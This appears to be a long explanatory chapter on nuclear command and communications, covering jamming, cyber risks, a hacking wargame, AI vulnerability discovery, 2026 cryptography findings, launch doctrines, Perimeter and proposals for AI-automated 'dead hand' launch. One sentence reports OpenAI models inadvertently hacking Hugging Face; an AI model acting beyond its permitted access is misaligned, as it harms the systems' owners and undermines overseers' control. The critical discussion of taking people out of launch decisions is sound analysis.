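Jamming drowns out a signal with noise. Military satellites resist it by hopping rapidly between frequencies in a secret pattern. If the signal hops among 1,000 channels, a jammer that doesn't know the pattern must spread its power across all of them, so each gets only a thousandth of it. Jamming stops when the jammer is destroyed or moves away, so a force that can wait may receive the order afterward.

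An attack on satellites could do longer-lasting damage, because a country can't replace a large communications satellite in a few days. But the attack would be hard to hide, and the victim might take it as the start of a nuclear attack, launch its aircraft and disperse its bombers.

Cyber intrusion could block an order, forge one or corrupt the information that leaders rely on. Strong authentication makes forgery difficult. Blocking may be easier, but operators have a good chance of noticing a dead link and trying another. Schneider considers attacks that undermine trust in data to carry the greatest risk of escalation. A leader who suspects that the data on his screens is false may also doubt a true report that no missiles are coming. Cortino and Murphy warn that an attacker could make such an intrusion look like someone else's work.

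### One system, two kinds of war

Many of these links now serve conventional forces too. The same satellite can carry a launch order and instructions to a destroyer, and the same sensor can detect nuclear and conventional missiles. Sharing saves money and gives both forces more capacity, but it also gives an enemy in a conventional war a good military reason to attack equipment that nuclear retaliation depends on.

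Schneider quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who argues that both sides in an American war with China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack shared systems. These attacks could badly degrade both sides' nuclear command, even if neither side intended that. Acton's earlier article, *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), criticised an American threat to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked US command and control. The threat may deter some attacks, but it also makes a mistaken attack far more dangerous.

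An example with invented figures shows how sharing satellites between nuclear and conventional forces changes what an attack on them implies. Suppose the enemy is secretly preparing a nuclear strike in five of every 100 conventional wars. An enemy preparing a nuclear strike attacks the communications satellites 90 per cent of the time. An enemy fighting only a conventional war attacks them 30 per cent of the time if they are shared, but only 1 per cent of the time if they are reserved for nuclear forces.

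| Satellites | Wars in which the enemy attacks them | Of these, wars with a nuclear strike coming |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 33 | 4 or 5 (14%) |
| Nuclear only | 5 or 6 | 4 or 5 (83%) |

Losing a shared satellite gives a leader much less reason to conclude that a nuclear attack is coming than losing an unshared one. But sharing would raise the number of purely conventional wars in which he loses the satellite from one to about 28. He might not reason calmly about the loss, and it would damage his communications links even if he did.

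By Schneider's reasoning, a separate nuclear network with a few central hubs also carries a risk, because an attacker would be more certain of what he is hitting and could be tempted into a deliberate disarming strike. The combination she considers safest, a separate network spread over many paths, is also the most expensive. These hypotheses are drawn from network theory and have not been tested in war.

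On 10 May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, Indian missiles struck Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India had ordinary military reasons to hit the base, which Pakistan's air force uses for transport and refuelling aircraft, but a Pakistani officer could reasonably have wondered whether the next missiles would be aimed at nuclear command. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that none was scheduled. A ceasefire began the same day.

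This case involved neighbouring sites more than a shared network, and it ended without nuclear use, but it shows that a state may attack very close to its rival's nuclear command for conventional reasons. Because Pakistan keeps its warheads and launchers apart, its commanders would also need working communication links to bring them together before they could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

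Nobody has a record of real cyberattacks on nuclear command during a crisis, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study how people might behave. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, which 95 teams played, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

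The researchers randomly gave teams an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way to hack into the neighbour's nuclear command and stop it from launching. The researchers told teams with the vulnerability that their own command had the same weakness. The two descriptions used nearly the same words, including the same uncertainty about how long the effect would last.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario |
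|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | – |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | – |

No team's written plan gave fear of losing control of its weapons as a reason for using nuclear weapons, although many analysts had expected a state with vulnerable command links to strike early for that reason. Many players in vulnerable teams said the weakness made them more cautious, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams with an exploit took bigger risks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or command, and 39 of those plans relied on hacking. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

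Only eight or nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent may be chance. The gap between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be chance. About half the teams had an exploit, including all those that used nuclear weapons. If having one made no difference, the probability of that would be less than 1 in 250.

The game has other limits. Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than they thought likely in practice, the other side never hit back, and only 16 per cent of the players called themselves nuclear experts. A real cabinet would also know that its decisions could kill millions. The restraint of the vulnerable teams was only partly reassuring, because some responded by delegating or automating launch authority.

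The results bear on Schelling's loop of mutual fear. Confidence that they could cut the enemy's communication links pushed these players to strike, while doubt about their own links did not. If real governments behave the same way, a state can protect itself partly by making an attacker unsure whether a hack would work, and a network with many different paths is a good way to create that doubt.

### AI for repair and AI for attack

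After an attack, operators would have to find out which links still worked while others kept failing. Software could monitor every link, detect a fault before a radio stopped working, and resend the order by another route within seconds. Schneider expects machine learning to help warning networks keep working after they lose some sensors.

Rerouting software can't restore a link that an attack has destroyed, however, and it may create the shared fault that redundancy is meant to avoid. If the software raises the chance that each of the three links works from 70 to 80 per cent, the chance that at least one works rises from 97.3 to 99.2 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of the software failing and disabling all three links would cancel that gain. A manual way of sending the order that doesn't depend on the software would keep most of the benefit.

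AI is also making software flaws quicker to find. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also argued that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That July, OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the same Inquirer article.

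Who gains depends heavily on how fast the defender can install repairs. Suppose a system has 20 hidden flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender finds and repairs a share d. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker knows at least one unrepaired flaw is

1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))²⁰

| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Attacker has a usable flaw |
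|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Both use AI, quick repairs | 20% | 90% | 33% |
| Both use AI, slow repairs | 20% | 50% | 88% |

The shares are invented, but the last row reflects a reasonable concern about nuclear systems. A web company can usually tolerate a bad update for an hour, but a faulty repair to a launch centre's software might block a real order or weaken the protection against a false one. Engineers therefore can't change that software on the day they find a flaw.

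Many nuclear communication links also have protection that a web company lacks, because they are old, specialised and cut off from the internet. An attacker must gain access before exploiting a flaw, and an AI that excels at finding flaws in common software may have had no access to their code. This protection weakens as the military replaces old equipment with networks that resemble civilian ones.

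### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography hides the content of a message and lets the receiver check who sent it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government, said they posed no immediate threat to the public, and are withholding the methods.

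The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, had already told operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect the official American standards for them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the first reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

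Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, points out that the government had explicitly denied an "immediate and widespread threat", but many people still took the warning to mean that current encryption was already broken.

Neither the companies nor the government has publicly linked the findings to nuclear command. The NSA's advice probably applies to nuclear links, because it covers national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control. But those links may not use the weakened methods. There is some reason to think the launch order doesn't, because crews check it against sealed codes that the military delivers in advance, and people who already share a secret don't need public-key cryptography. That cryptography is more likely to protect the systems around the order, such as software updates, maintenance records and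 ordinary messages. An enemy who could forge the signature on an update might get into equipment that they couldn't reach by forging an order.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later. For nuclear command, this threatens long-lived secrets such as war plans and network designs more than launch codes, which the military can replace.

AI has also been used to study shared-secret cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, and a stronger attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic later published papers on the mathematics behind two of the new official standards. They gave no practical way to break the standards, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident"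 in them over the long run. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connects the NSA's warning with those papers, but the joint statement of 5 December says the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the papers.

The sensible response is to make cryptography easy to replace, because the next method may fail too. That is hard on a satellite in orbit or an aircraft the military can't take out of service.

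### Replacing the old system

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command network anyway. Schneider and colleagues put the cost of moving from old analogue equipment to digital systems at more than $77 billion. As of May 2026, Cortino and Murphy gave these plans for the links that carry orders:

- The E-130J aircraft should take over communication with submarines from the E-6B in the late 2020s.
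- The Air Force is replacing the airborne equipment that can launch silo missiles.
- The E-4C should replace the E-4B flying command post in the mid to late 2030s.
- New satellites, called Evolved Strategic SATCOM, will replace the AEHF satellites.

The parts of the communications network are at different stages of development, and costs and delays have grown. In 2018 the Pentagon made the head of Strategic Command responsible for keeping the whole network in working order. This reduced the old problem of divided responsibility but did not end it.

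From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography. An executive order has also moved the deadline for completing the wider federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Equipment bought before the 2027 rule takes effect may keep its old cryptography for years. The E-4B is due to fly into the 2030s, so for some time an order may have to pass through both old and new equipment.

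Digital networks should make it easier to reroute messages and replace weak codes, but they also use more shared software. The 2020 testing instruction has no measures for failures of AI programs or for performance during a cyberattack. Hayes wants the military to test how often AI raises false alarms, how well communications switch to another link when one fails, and which faults could disable submarines, silos and bombers together. The last test matters most for c because such a fault could leave every surviving weapon without an order.

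## How states make up for a vulnerable deterrent: early launch, delegation and automation

A state that doubts that its weapons or its orders would survive an attack can try to compensate by launching on warning, authorizing officers in advance to retaliate, or automating part of the decision. Each of these makes retaliation more likely but also raises the risk of a launch by mistake or without authority. If survivable forces and communications remove the need for a fast decision, states that have them should take fewer of these risks.

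### Seven states and their launch rules

Britain is the best evidence that a nuclear power doesn't need to be able to fire quickly. Since 1998 its governments have kept the submarine on patrol at several days' notice to fire. The navy can shorten this in a crisis, but nobody in London has to decide within half an hour of a warning. If an attack destroys the government, the submarine's commander opens a sealed letter that the prime minister wrote on taking office. The letter is already on board, so an attacker can't block it by jamming or cutting communications. The weakness is that the prime minister wrote it without knowing who would attack or why. The contents are secret, so an attacker has to guess whether the prime minister ordered retaliation. Even if the attacker puts the odds at only 50%, that is a 50% chance of being hit with up to 40 warheads.

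The United States has far more submarines at sea than Britain but keeps the option to launch under attack. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) says the United States does so to protect its forces and to avoid having to put them back on alert in a crisis, which would be destabilising.

Russia would lose more by waiting, because many of its silo missiles carry several warheads. An attacker could use two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten. Under Russia's published nuclear policy, reliable information about a ballistic missile attack could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia also has mobile launchers and submarines in reserve.

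India and Pakistan are so close that a missile could fly from one to the other in ten minutes or less, which makes launching under attack almost impossible. Pakistan also stores its warheads separately from its missiles, so a few minutes' warning would be of little use anyway.

| State | Main forces | Warning of a missile attack | Launch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Submarines | A radar in Yorkshire and American data | Days of notice; a sealed letter if the government is destroyed |
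| United States | Silos, submarines, bombers | Satellites and radars | May launch under attack or wait |
| Russia | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Satellites and radars | May launch on warning; Perimeter, a Soviet-built backup, may still exist |
| China | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines | A few satellites and several large radars | Officially only retaliates; appears to be preparing to launch on warning |
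| India | Mobile launchers, aircraft, a few submarines | Radars, no known warning satellites | Promises not to strike first and to retaliate massively |
| Pakistan | Mobile launchers, aircraft | No known warning satellites | Has not ruled out striking first; stores warheads separately |
| North Korea | Mostly mobile launchers | No known warning satellites | A 2022 law orders an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command |

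### China's move towards early launch

For decades Chinese doctrine held that a state whose forces could survive an attack and retaliate needed neither early warning nor a fast decision. Cheng thinks China is now probably adopting what Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch under attack.

Much of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025):

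- China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then probably confirm the warning.
- China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can fire quickly.
- In December 2024 it launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do in a real counterstrike.

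Chinese military texts offer similar but less clear evidence. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science described launching before the enemy's warheads arrive. The 2020 edition dropped that passage but called for missile forces to keep a relatively high state of alert in ordinary times. China's government has not confirmed the change. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that official Chinese statements fall short of supporting the American claim.

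Even a silo with a missile in it may not be ready to fire a nuclear weapon. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles in January 2026, including any on submarines. If that is right, most of the missiles in the new silos normally have no warheads, and China could launch only a small part of its force on warning. It seems to be building a launch-on-warning capability that it could use in a crisis, after mounting more warheads, but that would give it little protection from a surprise attack in peacetime.

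The vulnerability of the silos would explain why China wants this option. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, models an American submarine missile attack on China's silos in 2035. Even if China had put armed missiles in all of its roughly 320 new silos, only two or three missiles would survive, less than one in a hundred. If China could launch in time in seven attacks out of ten, an average of 224 missiles would be launched before the attack could destroy them.

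Launching in time would be hard, though. If a submarine-launched missile arrives in 10 minutes and the alert comes after three or four, six or seven minutes remain to confirm the attack, reach the leader, get a decision and fire. Cheng cites Hans Kristensen's estimate that China's leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

It is also unclear how China would guard against a false alarm. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that China requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree, as the United States does. Chinese researchers publish often about using machine learning to combine data from many sensors into one assessment, and some expect AI to tell real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. But one fault in the combined system could make every sensor appear to agree. Richter and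 Tom cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing an attack.

Richter and Tom infer a secret procedure from what Chinese researchers publish, and they admit that they can't have high confidence in the result. China could have a strict two-sensor rule that nobody writes about. But they think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. In 2021 an expert in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to.

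### Whether safer forces bring slower decisions

A state with a hidden submarine and orders already on board can plan to wait, as Britain does, but not every state with survivable forces chooses to. The United States has such forces and still keeps the option to launch quickly. China had a small, vulnerable force for decades and never adopted launch on warning, perhaps because it lacked the technology and perhaps because its leaders thought an attacker could never be sure of destroying every missile.

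Whether a state has many silos predicts its early-launch rules better than the overall survivability of its force does. The United States, Russia and China all have large numbers of silos, and all have or seem to want the ability to launch before an attack lands. Britain, India and Pakistan don't rely on silos and have no publicly known plans for early launch. Early launch mainly helps silo missiles, so a state whose force is very survivable overall can still feel pressure to save the exposed part of it.

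Other explanations fit the same pattern. The three states with many silos are also the three with their own missile-warning satellites, so money and technology could explain both. The United States might retaliate on Britain's behalf, which makes waiting less risky for Britain. A state may also choose its launch rule before its weapons. If it already intends to launch on warning, it can accept putting missiles in silos because it plans to fire them before an attack arrives.

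Safer forces do not seem to bring slower decisions automatically. China's own history is a better test of this than a comparison with Britain, because its geography and political system have stayed much the same. Its force has become larger and more varied. In July 2026 it test-fired a submarine missile over more than 7,200 kilometres, which *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first maximum-range test of what is believed to be that type. Yet China appears to be moving towards early launch, probably because hundreds of its new missiles are in silos.

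China may have built the silos for several reasons. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size and shape of the force have depended on which country China's leaders saw as the main adversary. A force that seemed large enough against the Soviet Union might seem too small against the United States. Cheng lists other possible motives, including American missile defence, a possible war over Taiwan and Xi Jinping's wish for great-power status. Most of these could be true at once. Several have little to do with whether China's earlier force could survive an attack, so the build-up is weak evidence that vulnerability by itself leads states to prepare for faster launch.

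### Giving the order in advance

Early launch does not help a state whose leader dies before giving the order. The leader can prepare for this through pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders authority to launch if the leadership is killed or cut off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

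Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of killing or isolating any one person who can order retaliation. If only the leader can give the order, the attacker has an even chance of preventing it. If the leader and four commanders in different places all have that authority, and their chances are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them can still give it. But if each of the five has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of ordering a launch wrongly, the combined risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the leader alone.

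A leader can reduce that risk by letting commanders use their authority only after they lose contact with him. An ordinary breakdown in communications could then meet the condition, and it would be most dangerous in a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. Britain's letters avoid much of this danger because a submarine commander doesn't have to act quickly and can spend days finding out whether Britain has been destroyed.

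Authoritarian leaders have an extra reason to avoid pre-delegation, because an officer who can fire nuclear weapons is also a political threat. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to pre-delegate because Xi has centralised power and doubts the armed forces' reliability. Two commanders of China's missile force have lost their posts in his anti-corruption campaign. But if Xi keeps the decision to himself and also adopts launch on warning, officers must be able to reach him within a few minutes at any time of day.

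North Korea's approach is harder to interpret. In 2017 the political scientist Austin Long suggested that its leadership might not delegate launch authority in advance, in order to keep control. The country's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't describe any machine that would launch the strike, and "automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers. The clause may also be a bluff to discourage attempts to kill Kim. Even a bluff may be enough to deter an attack, because an attacker couldn't be sure that it was one.

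### Perimeter

The Soviet Union combined pre-delegation with automation in a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* give slightly different descriptions of it. Together they suggest this sequence:

1. Somebody activates the system. It doesn't start itself.
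2. Sensors look for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership or the General Staff.
4. If it can, the decision stays with them.
5. If it gets no response, it treats the leadership as dead and transfers launch authority to people lower down.
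6. Rockets carrying radio transmitters take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

The descriptions differ most at the fifth step. In one, authority passes to an official in a protected bunker. In the other, it passes to local commanders, and the system fires the communication rockets. Perimeter is mainly a form of pre-delegation with an automatic trigger if the official can refuse, but it is much closer to a machine that starts a nuclear strike if the rockets fly without anyone's consent. Accounts also differ on whether the system was ever fully deployed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it was, and that its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leaders.

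Some of those who worked on Perimeter thought it could also prevent a hasty launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command, later argued that it was meant to calm leaders who felt pressure to fire. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that it would retaliate if he died in a real attack but would do nothing after a false alarm, because there would be no explosions. Winnefeld's delayed order is similar, except that it goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, while Perimeter needs evidence of an explosion before it acts.

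The secrecy around Perimeter fits Yarynich's argument quite well. A system that the enemy doesn't know about does little to deter him, but it can still reassure the leaders who own it. How much it should reassure them depends on what they fear losing. The table again assumes that the invented state with 200 warheads launches early in seven attacks out of ten. It shows how many warheads being ready to launch early adds to the retaliation, with ordinary communications (c = 0.9) and with a backup that always gets the order through (c = 1).

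| Chance that a weapon survives | Gain from early launch, ordinary communications | Gain from early launch, perfect backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 107 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 11 |

Perimeter could therefore halve the value of early launch for a state whose weapons would survive an attack, but it makes almost no difference if the weapons would be destroyed. The Soviet Union had submarines and mobile missiles as well as silos, so Yarynich's argument was reasonable for part of its force. But the Soviet Union also kept the ability to launch on warning, and nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever waited because of Perimeter.

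A system that waits for explosions is much harder to fool than one that relies on missile warnings. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of the sensors wrongly detecting an explosion and a 1 in 100 chance of the link to the leaders failing. If these faults are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. If the same event can cause both, the chance could be closer to 1 in 10,000. A single nuclear accident near the command centre might cause both, which would leave the people in the bunker as the last safeguard.

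### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther, who also defended the option of launching silo missiles under attack, and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a system of its own. Their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* argues that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could shorten the warning of an attack so much that it cripples American nuclear command before the president can respond. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike. They therefore proposed considering an automated response system based on AI, an idea they admitted "might seem unfathomable". They have since repeated the case in a second essay.

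They are right that the president's time could run out. If a submarine missile arrives in 15 minutes, Blair's schedule leaves no time for a decision, while a machine could act in seconds. But their argument from shrinking warning times leads to a machine that acts on the warning, which gives up Perimeter's main safeguard of waiting for an explosion.

Schwartz and Horowitz collect the main objections to automating a launch. Some, such as hacking and the lack of data from real attacks, also apply to AI in warning systems. An automated launch could also happen too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Unlike the market, a city destroyed by a mistaken launch would not recover. Nearly all scholars, including those who see benefits for AI in nuclear systems, think that removing people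 from the launch decision carries substantial risk.

A machine that launches on every warning it accepts would have to be extremely reliable, because no president would be there to reject false alarms. The earlier estimate of 1 mistaken launch in 2,000 years assumed that the president would reject 99 false alarms in 100. To match that rate, the machine could accept a false warning no more than once every 2,000 years on average. Engineers would have to run it for about 6,000 years without an error to be 95 per cent confident that it met this standard. They could test many copies at once to save time, but they could not test them in 6,000 years' worth of real crises.

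The United States would also gain less from automated launch than most states. For the invented state with highly survivable weapons, an automated launch that always worked in time would raise retaliation only from 130 warheads to 160. If the fear is that the president will die or lose contact, a delayed order, a protected successor or more robust communications could reduce much of that risk without letting a machine decide whether an attack has begun. Lowther and McGiffin's case would be stronger for a state with only vulnerable silos and an enemy close by, but such a state would probably also have the poorest warning system to connect to the machine.

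### Using automation to threaten

A state might automate its nuclear weapons even if its forces are safe from attack. If both sides can retaliate, a threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that will fire regardless of the consequences could make the threat more convincing. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

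Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with British members of parliament (MPs) and members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO ally. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch the nuclear attack automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is on.

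The researchers ran the experiment three times, twice with samples of the public and once with MPs. Each member of the public read only one of these versions. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups. After the first survey, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, since it might have exaggerated the effect. The table shows the difference automation made.

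| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, compared with 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference, about 39% in both cases | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

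The results are inconsistent. Automation made the public believe the threat more, but only the first public sample became clearly less willing to defy it. MPs became less willing to defy the threat without finding it any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down might also be easier to justify to voters when the threat is so unusual. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

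The nine-point effect on MPs also depends on few people, about ten or eleven of the 117. In the earlier version of the study, the average shift on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18. That version also included a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicitly nuclear added about four points to the MPs' estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, while automating it added less than one point. A Russian leader who read these results might conclude that an explicit nuclear threat would achieve most of the effect without automation.

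A survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, in which ministers would have secret intelligence, advice from allies and days of argument. Most MPs are not nuclear experts, and few would take part in the decision. The scenario also removed the hardest problem for the side making the threat, proving that it has really given up control. A government could announce an automatic system and secretly keep an off switch. Its enemy would have good reason to suspect this, because few leaders want to leave their country's survival to a computer. The experiment shows how some people respond once they accept that the system is on, but it gives little evidence of how often a real opponent would believe that.

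If the opponent did believe the threat, it could make both sides less safe. People in the first sample thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely under automation. If real leaders' estimates rose similarly, so would q, the perceived chance that the enemy will fire, even if the leaders were sure that Russia didn't want a nuclear war. By Schelling's reasoning, they would then have more reason to strike first.

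### Whether confident states take fewer risks with AI

Horowitz hypothesizes that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Confident states can keep slower, older procedures. States that fear losing their forces or leaders may accept an unreliable automated system because the alternative looks worse. On this view, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than the United States, whose senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of nuclear command.

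Horowitz presents this as a question for future evidence, and names other factors that could matter as much:

- Technology: states will take the greatest risks if AI looks good enough to deploy but still has serious faults. Much slower or much faster progress could both be safer.
- Political system: an autocrat may distrust his officers and prefer a machine that puts fewer people between his order and the launch.
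- Beliefs about accidents: a government that credits careful planning for the safe end of the Cold War will worry less about adding complex software than one that credits luck.

Russia does not fit the hypothesis well. It has thousands of warheads, mobile launchers and submarines, and few analysts think anyone could disarm it. Yet it inherited Perimeter, is developing the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis, because a state's confidence that it can retaliate is no longer enough to predict what it will do.

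Confidence is also difficult to measure. If researchers infer a state's fear from the fact that it automated, the hypothesis can't be proved wrong. They would need separate evidence from before the decision, such as internal documents, changes in submarine patrols or a sudden effort to disperse missiles. They would also need to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, since software that predicts when a lorry needs repair has little bearing on Horowitz's claim.

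The hypothesis would gain support if a state automated part of its launch process soon after losing confidence in its submarines, and reversed the change once new ones entered service. Comparing the same state at different times would hold its political system roughly constant. The hypothesis would lose support if a state with very safe forces automated first, especially to threaten others, as in the Estonia scenario, or if vulnerable autocrats kept refusing to automate because they feared losing control. Comparing Russia and India would also help, because Russia has the safer force and India is the democracy. If India took more risks with AI, confidence in a state's forces would look like the better explanation, whereas if Russia did, the political system or the wish to coerce would.

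Even good evidence would leave room for doubt, because there are only nine nuclear states. Suppose three of them eventually automate launch decisions. The chance that these would be the three least confident states purely by luck is 1 in 84, but the chance that at least two of them would be among the three least confident is 23 per cent.

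## Judging what the adversary intends

A state that is sure it could retaliate can still start a war by misreading its enemy. In the earlier example of Kent's index, leaders had a reason to strike first once they thought an enemy attack was 47 per cent likely, and protecting both sides' forces raised that threshold to 85 per cent. A leader who wrongly thought an attack was 60 per cent likely would then have no reason to strike first, but one who was wrongly 90 per cent sure still would.

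A state may also misread its adversary well short of nuclear war. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) distinguishes accidental escalation, which comes from a malfunction or mishap, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other takes the action as more threatening than it was. Inadvertent escalation can happen even when every machine works as designed. Hidden submarines do not prevent it, because it happens when people misjudge what the other side is doing.

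### Precautions that look like preparations

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of such errors in 1976. As Payne (2026) summarises it in *AI Arms and Influence*, his central claim was that leaders' mental biases distort their reading of an adversary, and that hostility can spiral between states that began with no wish to fight. People fit new evidence to what they already believe. They tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they mistake a rival's alarm for aggression. They also see more planning in a rival's behaviour than there is.

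The security dilemma makes these errors dangerous. Most steps that protect a state also make it better able to attack. A government may disperse its missiles, send its submarines to sea and move its leaders into bunkers because it fears a nuclear strike or because it is about to launch one. Its rival sees the movements but not the reason for them, so it takes precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the first government's fears.

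In the milder example of Schelling's loop, each side's fear grew from 10 per cent to 20. If A misreads an exercise and starts at 20 per cent instead of 10, A's fear settles at 33 per cent and B's at 27. B's fear ends up a third higher than in the original example, although B has misread nothing.

Jervis also saw that no single policy suits every adversary. Firmness restrains a state that wants to expand but frightens one that only wants to be safe. Concessions would reassure the frightened state, but they encourage one that wants to expand. A government therefore has to know which kind it faces, which is hard because both kinds describe themselves as defensive.

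### RYaN and Able Archer

The Soviet Union tried to answer that question partly by computer. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered a worldwide watch for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for such an attack. Historians know about it largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, and from a review written in 1990 for the US president's intelligence advisory board and declassified in 2015.

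KGB officers abroad had to count lit windows and parked cars at ministries, follow the movements of senior officials and watch for blood drives. Moscow asked the London office to track the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

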